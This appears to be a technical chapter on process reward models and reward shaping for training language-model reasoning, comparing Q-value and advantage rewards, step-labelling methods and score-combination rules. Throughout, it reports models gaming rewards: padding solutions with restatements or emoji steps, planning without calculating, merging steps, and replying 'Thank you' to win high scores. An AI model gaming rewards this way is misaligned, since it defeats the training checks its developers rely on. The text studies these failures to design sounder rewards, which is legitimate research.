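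### Rewarding the chance of success or the change in it

For written reasoning, designers often estimate a partial solution's chance of success by having a model complete it many times, then base the step reward on this estimate. The result depends heavily on whether the reward is the estimate itself or the change in it from one step to the next.

Suppose a model restates the problem three times, and its chance of success stays at 0.8. If the reward for each step is the chance of success after that step, the restatements earn 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, more than the reward of 1 for a right answer. If the reward is instead the change in that chance, they earn 0. Rewarding the change is potential-based shaping with the chance of success as the potential.

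The chance of success after a step is the step's Q-value under μ, the policy that completes the solution, whereas the usual Q-value assumes the best possible continuation. Subtracting μ's expected reward before the step gives the step's *advantage* under μ. Jia and colleagues proved that advantages under any policy μ are safe to use as process rewards, while Q-values can be misleading.

Their counterexample has two steps. The first step goes left or right and earns nothing. The second step earns 1 or 0 on the left, and 2/3 or 1/2 on the right. The best policy goes left and earns 1. The policy μ also goes left, but it takes the worse second step on either side.

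Under μ, going left has a Q-value of 0 and going right has 1/2. Each second step has a Q-value equal to its reward. Each advantage is the Q-value minus what μ would earn from that point, which is 0 at the start, 0 on the left and 1/2 on the right. The totals below assume the agent takes the better second step.

| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
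| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q-values goes right and loses 1/3, because the sum includes the reward on the right twice, once as an expected reward at the first step and again when the agent collects it. Without discounting, an advantage is the true reward for the step plus the change in μ's expected reward, so the advantages add up to the true reward minus what μ would earn from the start, which is zero here. The advantage is therefore the shaped reward with μ's expected reward as the potential.

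Jia and colleagues also bound the loss when a network's imperfect predictions of the advantages replace the true reward. The loss is at most 2H√C × e, plus any loss from the training algorithm itself. Here H is the number of steps and e is the root-mean-square error of the predictions. C is again a coverage ratio, now comparing how often any policy could take a step with how often that step occurs in the data used to measure e. With ten steps, C = 4 and an error of 0.01, the bound allows a loss of up to 0.4. Errors in a potential are much safer, because they cancel if the agent still receives the true outcome reward and the step rewards are exact differences in the potential.

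### Progress measured by a second model

*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to language models. At the time, step rewards from automatic labels had improved on outcome reward models by only 1–2%. The paper proposed rewarding each step by how much it changes the chance that a separate model, the *prover*, will succeed. This change is the prover's advantage. The full reward is the outcome plus α times this advantage, where α is a weight. Training used policy gradients.

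The prover is separate from the model being trained because a policy gradient already uses the model's own advantages, so adding them again would only repeat the outcome signal. The prover must also be of medium strength. A very weak prover fails after every step and a very strong one succeeds after every step, so in both cases the advantages are close to zero.

One way to make a stronger prover is to give a model K tries and count a success if any is right. If a single try succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. The table shows an example where q is 0.3 after a good step and 0.1 after a bad one.

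| Tries | Success after the good step | Success after the bad step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

With four tries, the prover separates the steps about twice as well as with one, but with 32 it hardly separates them. Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much one update improves the model. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more between the model's possible steps and falls when they contradict the model's own advantages, so a prover can be weaker than the model it helps to train.

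They tested this on Gemma 2 models from 2024, using competition-style mathematics problems. They estimated the prover's chance of success by sampling solutions from it, cutting them off after each step and sampling further completions from there. They then trained a network to predict the results. Reinforcement learning with these step rewards raised accuracy by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter model and by 15% for the 9-billion-parameter model. Both gains were more than 7% larger than with an outcome reward model alone, and training reached the outcome-only accuracy about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both models, although they soon overtook it during training.

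A model trained with the prover's Q-values as step rewards, instead of its advantages, learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often got the answer wrong. For example, when asked how many ways there are to choose 4 committee members from 25 people, it wrote the right formula but answered 104,005 instead of 12,650.

In this algorithm, the prover's score for a step affects only that step, so the model couldn't accumulate rewards by restating the problem several times. It settled on restating because training samples steps and raises the probability of each in proportion to its score. A restatement that scores 0.8 becomes much more likely even if another first step would have scored 0.9, so the model settled before it found anything better. Setlur and colleagues note that Q-values and advantages would give the same result if each update could consider every possible step.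 With sampled steps, advantages avoid the problem because a restatement has an advantage of about zero, so training barely raises its probability.

Jia and colleagues' guarantee also doesn't cover scoring each step separately, because it applies to an agent that maximises the sum of advantages over the whole attempt. In their two-step example, a model that already chooses well at the second step has Q-values of 1 for left and 2/3 for right. Adding α times μ's advantage for the first step alone gives 1 for left and 2/3 + α/2 for right. If α is above 2/3, the wrong direction scores higher, so α, the weight on the prover, has to stay modest.

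None of this detects an invalid step that still leads to the right answer. The false subtraction in the egg problem, for example, has an advantage close to zero. If a guess always passes the check, the step that makes the guess counts as progress. Setlur and colleagues deliberately accept that invalid steps can go undetected, arguing that a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps to discover a solution.

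### What group-level training does to the guarantee

GRPO usually gives each attempt a single reward. Without discounting, the shaping rewards over an attempt add up to −Φ(question), because every other term cancels. This sum is the same for every attempt at that question, so subtracting the group's average removes it. Exact potential-based shaping therefore has no effect when GRPO uses one undiscounted reward per attempt.

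Potential-based shaping can still help a policy gradient method that credits each step with the rewards that follow it. Shaping lowers the total reward that follows a step by the potential of the state before that step. This doesn't change the average direction of the updates over many attempts, but a good potential makes them less noisy.

If shaping changes the result of training with one reward per attempt, the method must not meet all of the theorem's conditions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a model to score how clear and efficient a line of reasoning is. Wrong answers earn 0, and right answers earn between 0.8 and 1 depending on this score. They present the reward as potential-based shaping and claim that it preserves the set of best policies.

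The new reward can change which policy is best, because the finished answer has a potential above zero, so the quality score stays in the total. If two right answers have quality scores of 0.1 and 0.9, the outcome reward is the same for both, but the new reward is 0.82 for the first and 0.98 for the second. A less accurate policy can also get a higher average reward. A policy that is always right with a quality of 0.1 averages 0.82, while one that is right 90% of the time with a quality of 0.9 averages 0.882.

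That change may be what the designer wants, since the aim was to favour better reasoning. No wrong answer can get a higher reward than a right one, and accuracy rose in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 31.8% on science and general reasoning benchmarks, compared with 27.9% when trained on right answers alone. The shaping theorem doesn't justify this reward, so the case for it has to rest on experimental results.

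*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses score differences to train a model that can run code to crop or enlarge an image. The model must answer once just before it uses the tool and again afterwards. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0, and the step reward is the second score minus the first. The full method averaged 72.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 67.5% for a version that rewarded the sum of the two scores. With the sum, the model could gain by writing its answer early, which raised both scores. That version's accuracy rose fastest early in training but ended below that of plain GRPO.

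Rewarding the difference closes that loophole but still lets a model gain by holding back its reasoning, answering wrongly at first and then correcting itself. That model gets a difference of 2, while one that is right both times gets 0. Exact shaping would also reward the change from the start of the attempt to the first answer, so the penalty for a bad first answer would cancel the reward for the later improvement, but Feng and colleagues leave that part out. Their model doesn't seem to have learned this trick, since it used its tools less often than comparable models. They acknowledge that, because they use GRPO, the shaping theorem supports the method's soundness but doesn't fully guarantee it.

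They also normalise the differences within each group by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If one attempt in a group of eight has a positive difference and the other seven have 0, that attempt gets about 2.6 after normalisation, whether its difference was 1 or 2. If all eight final answers are right, every attempt gets the same outcome reward, and the step reward strongly influences which attempts training favours.

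Normalising individual step rewards by subtracting their batch average makes the total reward depend on the number of steps. Suppose the average step raises the chance of success by 0.05. Subtracting this average takes 0.25 from a five-step solution and 0.5 from a ten-step solution, which gives the agent a reason to leave steps out. If the average change is negative, subtracting it adds reward for every extra step, so padding again increases the total reward. Dividing all the step rewards by a fixed number is safe because it only rescales Φ.

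## Training a model to score steps when no rule can

A program can check whether a graph has an edge from A to B, but it can't reliably tell whether a sentence in a written proof follows from the one before. For steps like these, a designer can train a process reward model (PRM) on labelled examples. Some labels record whether a step is correct, and others record whether it tends to lead to an accepted answer. The two kinds of label mostly agree, but they differ on false steps that still lead to the right answer.

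### Building a PRM

The first task is to split each solution into steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines. Neither method guarantees that a step contains exactly one inference.

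Each step then gets a label y, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. Both teams ignored everything after the first bad step, since "correct" has no clear meaning once a solution builds on a false number.

The PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. The designer replaces the part that predicts the next word with a small network that outputs a number p between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. Training reduces the loss

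−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For a bad step, the loss is 2.3 if the PRM gives it a score of 0.9, but only 0.1 if the PRM gives it 0.1. After training, the PRM can score all the steps of a new solution in a single pass.

### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected the same kind of label as Uesato and colleagues, but on a much larger scale and for competition problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Labellers could also mark a step as neutral, for example if it was technically valid but a poor idea.

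To get more out of each label, the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly despite a wrong final answer. In a smaller simulation, a similar selection method made labels about 2.6 times as efficient. But selecting solutions this way also meant that labellers saw relatively few that reached the right answer through wrong steps.

Lightman and colleagues used the PRM to choose the best of many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. The PRM's choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions, with 100 solutions each, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome-supervised reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

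These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison in which they trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large PRM to generate them. When each small model chose the best of 500 solutions, those trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels, whatever the amount of training data. This is direct evidence that labels from a strong PRM can be used to train a weaker one, but only indirect evidence about human labels.

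Outcome labels from the large PRM also worked better than labels from checking the final answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the large PRM's better handling of solutions that reached the right answer by luck. They never used the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their results are about choosing between solutions, not reinforcement learning.

### Labels from sampled continuations

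*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a second language model, the *completer*. The completer finishes the solution eight times from each step, and a program compares the answers with the known one. The step's *soft label* is the share of right answers, and its *hard label* is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise.

Of eight continuations from the false step 48 − 5 = 44 in the egg problem, six end in the accepted answer, 7 boxes, and the other two contain a division error.

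| Label | What it records | Value for 48 − 5 = 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | whether the step is correct | 0 |
| Hard continuation label | whether any continuation passed the check | 1 |
| Soft continuation label | the share of continuations that passed | 0.75 |
| Language-model judge | whether another model thinks the step is correct | 0 if the judge notices the error |

The continuation labels accurately reflect whether a step can lead to a passing answer. Both 43 and 44 eggs fill 7 boxes, so a solution with the false step still has a good chance of passing. The soft label estimates the step's Q-value for the completer, under the same final check as the outcome reward. If a shortcut passes that check, it also gets a high label, so a guess that always passes gets eight out of eight.

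Continuation labels can still help when the learner is faulty. In the path-planning task, the final check rejects every path with an illegal jump, so all eight continuations of A, D, B would fail and the jump from D to B would get a label of 0. The legal move from A to B would get a label above 0 as long as the completer sometimes reached T. These labels would separate moves that Q-learning had left tied. If the final check is faulty, though, the labels only transfer its errors to the individual steps.

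An estimate from eight continuations is also noisy. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time after a bad step, at least one continuation succeeds in 57% of cases (1 − 0.9⁸), which gives the step a hard label of 1. If it succeeds only 5% of the time after a correct step in a hard problem, that step gets a hard label of 0 in 66% of cases. Requiring more successes would reduce the first error but increase the second. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested this and found that PRMs got worse as the required number rose.

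Wang, Li and colleagues used their process reward model as the reward in policy-gradient training with PPO. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on grade-school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. When an outcome-supervised reward model gave the reward instead, accuracy reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Accuracy here is the share of final answers that were right, so we can't tell from it whether the steps became more valid.

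Labelling one solution of 16 steps this way takes 128 continuations. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the number to about 32 with a binary search for the first error. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If any continuation succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first half. But the search assumes that no right answer can follow a wrong step. In the egg problem, continuations from the false subtraction succeed, so the search would look for the error later.

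### Language-model judges

A third way to label steps is to ask a strong language model whether each one is correct. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba compared all three sources of labels by training a PRM on each, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions. For each solution, the PRM must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the PRM's accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions. A PRM that finds the first error in 53% of the flawed solutions and clears 95% of the flawless ones scores 68, while a PRM that approves every solution scores 0.

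The last column of the table covers only solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer, as in the egg problem.

| Source of labels | ProcessBench F1 | Errors found behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 28.9 | 3.8% |
| Continuations, new and larger dataset | 40.1 | not listed |
| Language-model judge, same new dataset | 46.5 | not listed |
| Humans, PRM800K | 56.5 | 38.2% |
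| Judge and continuations in agreement | 73.5 | 53.9% |
| The same, with a 72-billion-parameter PRM | 78.3 | 58.1% |

The PRM trained on human labels found ten times as many errors behind right answers as the one trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels. We would expect this if continuation labels miss the same errors as the answer check. The two datasets also contain different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. The comparison uses percentages averaged over four problem sets, one of which has only seven solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. On the largest set, which has 259 such solutions, the PRM trained on human labels found the error in 28.2% and the other PRM in 1.2%.

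The ranking changed when the PRMs were used to choose the best of eight solutions. The PRM trained on the larger set of continuation labels picked a right answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. A majority vote did better than both, at 66.2%. This test counts only final answers, so rejecting a solution that is right by luck does not improve a PRM's score. A designer who relies on this test may therefore choose a PRM that misses false steps.

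The best PRMs in the table were trained only on solutions for which the judge and the continuations agreed on the location of the first error. In one test, about 40% of the data survived this filter. The filter would discard the egg solution, because a good judge flags the second step while the continuations indicate no error. It therefore removes many lucky errors that would otherwise count as good steps, though it doesn't label them correctly. The PRM probably learns to recognise false steps from solutions in which the error led to a wrong answer.

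A correctness label can expose a faulty check only if the labeller judges the step accurately and has the right instructions. A labeller told to look only for errors would approve the error-free numerical searches that Ren and colleagues found. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to reject unreasonable steps as well as incorrect ones, so those labellers could catch more shortcuts.

### Ranking steps by Q-value

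The standard loss treats each step as a separate yes-or-no question. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) proposes scoring the steps of a solution relative to one another. In its Process Q-value Model (PQM), a step's Q-value represents the chance that an ideal policy will reach the right answer from that step.

Suppose a solution takes three steps, the policy gets each one right 90% of the time and any error is fatal. The chance of success is 0.73 at the start, 0.81 after one correct step, 0.9 after two and 1 after three. It rises because there are fewer chances left to make a mistake. If the policy can sometimes recover from an error, each further wrong step leaves fewer chances to do so, and the Q-value falls. Theorem 3.5 in the paper gives the full order:

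later wrong steps < first wrong step ≪ start < first correct step < later correct steps

PQM learns this order by comparing each correct step with the correct steps before it and with all the wrong steps. Writing Q for the PRM's score, the loss for correct step t is

−log [exp(Q_t) / (Σ exp(Q_correct) + Σ exp(Q_wrong + ζ))]

The first sum runs over the start, whose score is fixed at 0, and the correct steps up to and including t. The second sum runs over the wrong steps. The margin ζ makes each wrong step count as if it scored ζ points higher. With ζ = 4, a wrong step that scores 4 points below a correct one counts as tied with it, so training keeps pushing the two apart.

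The loss ignores the order among wrong steps because every step after the first error is labeled wrong in the training data without being checked. A version that included this order did worse.

Li and Li tested PQM by having it choose the best of 128 solutions to competition problems. When the solutions came from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, PQM chose a correct one 51.4% of the time, compared with 39.8% for a PRM trained with the standard loss. With solutions from two smaller models, its lead was only two to three points. In one of their examples, a solution gets a sign wrong while rearranging an equation. PQM's estimate of success fell from 0.48 to 0.004 at that step, while the standard PRM's score fell only from 0.85 to 0.63.

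However, PQM was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, and a better ranking method can't correct a wrong label. Those labels mark the false subtraction in the egg problem as correct, so the loss would push its score above that of the true step before it. The theorem assumes that success is more likely from a correct partial solution than from a wrong one, but in this problem a solution with 44 eggs reaches the accepted answer as reliably as one with 43.

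### Scores that multiply to the chance of success

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, objected that PQM's rankings don't say how the step scores relate to the final result. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), estimates for each step the probability h that the solution goes wrong there, given that it was on track until then. "Wrong" here means that the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The chance that the solution is still on track after t steps is

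S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_t)

At the last step, S is the estimated chance that the answer is right. If a three-step solution has h values of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.1, S is 0.95 after the first step, 0.475 after the second and 0.43 after the third. The reward for each step is log(1 − h), so the three rewards are −0.05, −0.69 and −0.11. They add up to log(0.43), so the total reflects the estimated chance of success, and the second step receives most of the penalty.

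CRM trains on Math-Shepherd's data. If the answer is right, the loss raises the final S, which lowers h for every step. If the answer is wrong, the loss lowers the final S and raises h at the first wrong step. When CRM chose the best of 128 solutions, its accuracy was 38.2% without any labels for the first wrong step, 47.6% with a tenth of them and 56.6% with all of them, so a tenth of the labels gave about half the gain.

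The paper derives the step reward from potential-based shaping, with log S as the potential. But it keeps the potential of the finished solution and sets the original reward to zero. The policy therefore maximises CRM's estimate of success, and the shaping theorem does not protect against errors in that estimate.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested CRM as a reward with a policy-gradient method, without access to the true answers. On 500 competition problems, the trained model reached 77.8%, compared with 71.6% for a standard PRM, 72.0% for PQM and 76.2% for training on checked answers. Adding the answer check to CRM raised its result to 80.4%. With the standard PRM and PQM, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the text became long and repetitive. This didn't happen with CRM, which the researchers attribute to the link between its step rewards and the outcome. Another likely reason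 is that CRM's rewards are never positive, so extra steps can't increase the total reward.

CRM can't detect a faulty check either. When a solution contains a false step but reaches an accepted answer by luck, CRM's loss lowers h for every step, including the false one.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

People who judge whether a solution is right usually check its steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong et al., 2026) uses this idea to train a PRM without step labels. In its method, TIPS, a language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and gives a verdict on the whole. The model earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the known outcome and 0 otherwise. GRPO then reinforces everything the model wrote in the better attempts, including the step labels.

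TIPS raised the ProcessBench F1 of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 60.3 to 85.2 with only 3,200 labelled outcomes. The written reasoning was essential. In a test with a related model, F1 rose by 13.9 points with reasoning and by 0.7 without it.

The paper also gives a lower bound on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

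All the terms are in bits. The first is the uncertainty about the outcome D before the model starts reasoning, given only its first impression R of the solution. The second measures the errors in the model's final verdicts, where P_e is the error rate. The third is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain given both R and the correct step labels Y. If the first term is 1 bit, the verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits) and the third term is 0.2 bits, the reasoning must contain at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. The bound doesn't guarantee that the step labels the model writes are correct.

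If many solutions reach the right answer by luck, the third term grows and the bound can drop to zero. The reward can then discourage good judgement. A model that flags the false subtraction and predicts that the egg solution fails gets no reward if the outcome label comes from the answer check. To earn the reward, it would have to flag the step and still predict that the answer passes.

A model can also learn to predict outcomes without checking the steps properly. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with TIPS, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ability to find errors peaked early and then declined. A version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did not show this decline.

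In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also avoid step labels but require expert solutions as well as outcomes. They use four per problem, generated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Training alternates between updating the PRM and updating the model. The PRM is trained to give higher average scores to expert solutions and lower ones to the model's own failed attempts. The model is then trained by policy gradient on the outcome reward plus the PRM's scores multiplied by 0.05 or 0.1.

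With a 4-billion-parameter model, rePIRL averaged 41.6% on five mathematics benchmarks and 39.8% in coding, compared with 38.4% and 35.5% for the same policy-gradient method using outcome rewards alone. The PRM's score measures how closely a step resembles the experts' work, not whether the step is correct or likely to lead to success. rePIRL also treats the model's own successful attempts as expert solutions, so a shortcut that passed the outcome check would become an example to follow.

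### Accuracy and cost

PRMs have become much better at finding the first wrong step. On ProcessBench, the best PRM in the 2025 comparison by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had 72 billion parameters and scored 78.3. In 2026, TIPS scored 85.2 with 4 billion parameters. Without special training, GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 and Claude-4.7-Opus 79.3, while o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9.

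Progress outside mathematics has been slower. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a PRM can find the first error made by an agent that uses software tools, TIPS raised the accuracy of the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent often fails because it left something out or searched in the wrong place, so there may be no clearly invalid step to find.

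A fairly accurate PRM may still make too many mistakes to serve as a penalty. On the hardest ProcessBench problems, the 72-billion-parameter PRM found the error in 64.8% of flawed solutions and correctly found no error in 78.8% of flawless ones. If flawless solutions had ten steps and false alarms were independent, the PRM would wrongly flag about 2.4% of valid steps.

Suppose we apply these rates to the earlier ten-step path with γ = 0.9 and a penalty of 1. False alarms would lower the value of the valid route from 0.387 to about 0.23. An immediate illegal jump, caught 64.8% of the time, would be worth about 0.35, so the agent would still cheat. Without discounting, the valid route would be worth about 0.76, so the agent would choose it.

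Newer methods need less computation for labels but can add computation elsewhere. Labelling 860,000 ten-step solutions with eight continuations per step would take about 69 million continuations, whereas TIPS needs only a few thousand outcomes. But a TIPS model has to write out its reasoning for every solution it judges, which averaged about 1,800 tokens in one test, while an ordinary PRM scores a solution in one pass. Because the PRM judges every attempt during reinforcement learning, scoring can end up taking more computation than labelling. With rePIRL, training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics took 13.3 hours, compared with 9 hours using outcome rewards alone.

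### Why DeepSeek-R1 dropped PRMs

DeepSeek-R1, a widely copied reasoning model from January 2025, was trained without a process reward model (PRM). *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons its developers gave after their early attempts to use one failed. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and requires a retraining pipeline. They trained the first version, R1-Zero, using GRPO with rules that checked the answer and the format.

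Defining a step is still difficult. In one experiment from *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model learned to put its whole solution into a single long step. Judging steps has become easier since then, at least in mathematics.

Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a PRM may need retraining as the language model learns. The model's texts differ more and more from the PRM's training data, so the PRM's scores become less reliable. CRM's stable runs suggest that reward hacking isn't inevitable, but they don't rule it out in longer training.

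Other developers have kept PRMs and changed how they train them. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rStar-Math improves its PRM with a process preference model. PRIME (2025) needs no step labels and updates its PRM alongside the policy, as rePIRL does. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that PRMs often choose between solutions better than outcome reward models do, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

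Regular updates help a PRM keep up with the model it trains, but they don't correct a faulty check. PRIME's updates use outcome rewards, and rePIRL treats accepted attempts as expert work. In both cases, the PRM can learn to reward a shortcut soon after the model discovers it.

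## Combining step scores with the outcome reward

A PRM scores every step, but training also requires a rule for combining those scores with each other and with the outcome reward. Depending on the rule, the same step scores can give a higher reward to a correct solution or to a wrong one padded with unnecessary steps.

Suppose a correct solution has two steps, and the PRM scores each 0.9. A wrong solution restates the problem six times, scoring 0.9 each time, and ends with a false step that scores 0.1.

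| Rule | Correct solution | Padded wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Average the scores | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Multiply the scores | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Take the lowest score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Count only shortfalls below 0.9 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Add the scores, but only if the answer is right | 1.8 | 0 |

The wrong solution scores higher than the correct one only under the plain sum. But restatements can inflate the average too. With twenty restatements at 0.98 each, the wrong solution would average 0.94.

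A wrong solution with enough padding outscores a correct one, however large an outcome reward is added to the sum of step scores. If a right answer earns 5, the correct solution totals 6.8 and the wrong one 5.5, but two more restatements raise the wrong one to 7.3. Giving step scores only to solutions with right answers prevents this, but it still rewards padding in those solutions. Six restatements before the two correct steps would raise the sum of step scores from 1.8 to 7.2.

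### Padding and two ways to limit it

This kind of padding also appeared in real training. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on competition mathematics with PPO. The reward was 5 for a correct answer plus the PRM scores, and the PRM was trained on Math-Shepherd-style continuation labels.

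In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It began with short steps such as "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9, and later wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but step scores are never negative, so each extra step still increased the total reward. The attempt earned 146 in total, so it must have had more than 140 steps.

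Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. *Clip* is the shortfall rule from the table, with a threshold η:

reward for step k = min(score_k − η, 0)

No step's reward can exceed 0, so padding with extra steps can't raise the total. But if the threshold η is too high, valid steps reduce the total. With η at 0.9, for example, ten valid steps that score 0.8 each reduce it by 1.

*Delta* pays the difference between neighbouring scores:

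reward for step k = score_k − score_(k+1)

The next-to-last step keeps its own score and the last step gets nothing. When the rewards are added up, the scores cancel except for the first step's. In the example above, both solutions get 0.9, so only the outcome reward distinguishes them.

PPO, however, credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, this sum is the step's own score plus the outcome reward, except at the last step, where it is the outcome reward alone. If the outcome reward for a right answer is 5, a restatement that scores 0.9 on the way to that answer gets a credit of 5.9, while writing the answer immediately gets 5. So Delta seems to leave some incentive to delay the answer. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because no clipped score is above 0.

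The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set, both when the model always picks the most likely next token and when it samples at random. An epoch is one pass through the training questions.

| Reward | Likeliest tokens | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Right answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus PRM scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus normalised PRM scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
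| Plus normalised PRM scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Plus PRM scores with Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus PRM scores with Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus PRM scores with Clip, then Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clip and Delta clearly prevented the damage, but the PRM may not have added much. Across the six models that Gao and colleagues trained, the PRM with both rules beat the right-answer reward alone by an average of about 0.4 points with greedy decoding and 1.2 points with random sampling.

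They also tested two common remedies for long answers, dividing the total score by the number of steps and subtracting a penalty for each step. Under both, repeating a solution's last sentence enough times could still raise its score. With division, this happens whenever the repeated sentence scores above the solution's average. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.7 and 0.9 averages 0.8, and adding eight more copies of the second step raises the average to 0.88.

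### Counting only the worst step

When researchers use a PRM to choose between finished solutions, they often judge each solution by its lowest step score. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, brought this rule into training with a method called PURE. It maximises the expected value of

min(score_1, …, score_n)

Every step up to and including the worst one gets this minimum as its credit, and later steps get 0. The earlier steps get the same credit as the worst one because they led the model to it.

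In practice, PURE gives each step a weight and then adds the weighted scores as usual:

weight of step i = exp(−score_i/T) / Σ exp(−score_j/T)

With T = 0.1, the value they used, the false step in the padded solution gets 99.8% of the weight, and the weighted scores add up to about 0.10. In the correct solution, each of the two steps gets half the weight, and the total is 0.9. Each total is almost exactly the lowest step score in its solution. The rest of the training code can stay as it is.

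Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it with a policy-gradient method that compares each attempt at a question with the average of the other attempts. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average accuracy had fallen from its initial 39.5% to around 30%. Training with the minimum score stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

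Even with the minimum, the model began to exploit the PRM's scores around training step 270 when they were the only reward. The PRM reward rose while the share of right answers dropped sharply. Cheng and colleagues describe three ways their models exploited the PRM, each with a different cause.

When step scores were summed, the model learned to describe a plan without carrying it out. Asked to compute a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use and calculated nothing. Such steps scored higher than attempts at a solution, which can contain errors. In one failed attempt, training on the sum made the planning steps more likely and the wrong solution steps less likely. Training on the minimum score made every step less likely, with the largest decrease for the first wrong step.

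The model learned to leave out the blank lines that separate steps, so the process reward model (PRM) scored a whole solution as a single step. This happened because an early version of training subtracted a baseline, the average reward per step, once for every step, which penalized solutions with more steps. If the baseline is 0.3, a three-step solution with a total reward of 0.9 ends up at 0, while a one-step solution with the same total ends up at 0.6. A baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps solved this.

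The model wrote no solution steps and replied only with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. The PRM gave such replies high scores because its input is only the question and the text so far, which doesn't show that no solution will follow. Long training on PRM scores alone usually ended this way.

The minimum rule makes empty replies attractive for another reason. Each additional step is another chance for the PRM to give a correct step a low score, and one such error is enough to spoil a solution's reward. A reply like "Thank you" carries less of this risk because it contains very little that the PRM could mark as wrong.

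Cheng and colleagues prevented the empty replies by rewarding the model for matching verified answers as well as for its PRM scores. They used PRM scores on all 8,000 training problems but supplied verified answers for only 800. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for the best saved version of each model.

| Model | Before training | Verified answers for all problems | PRM only | PRM plus 10% verified answers |
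|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

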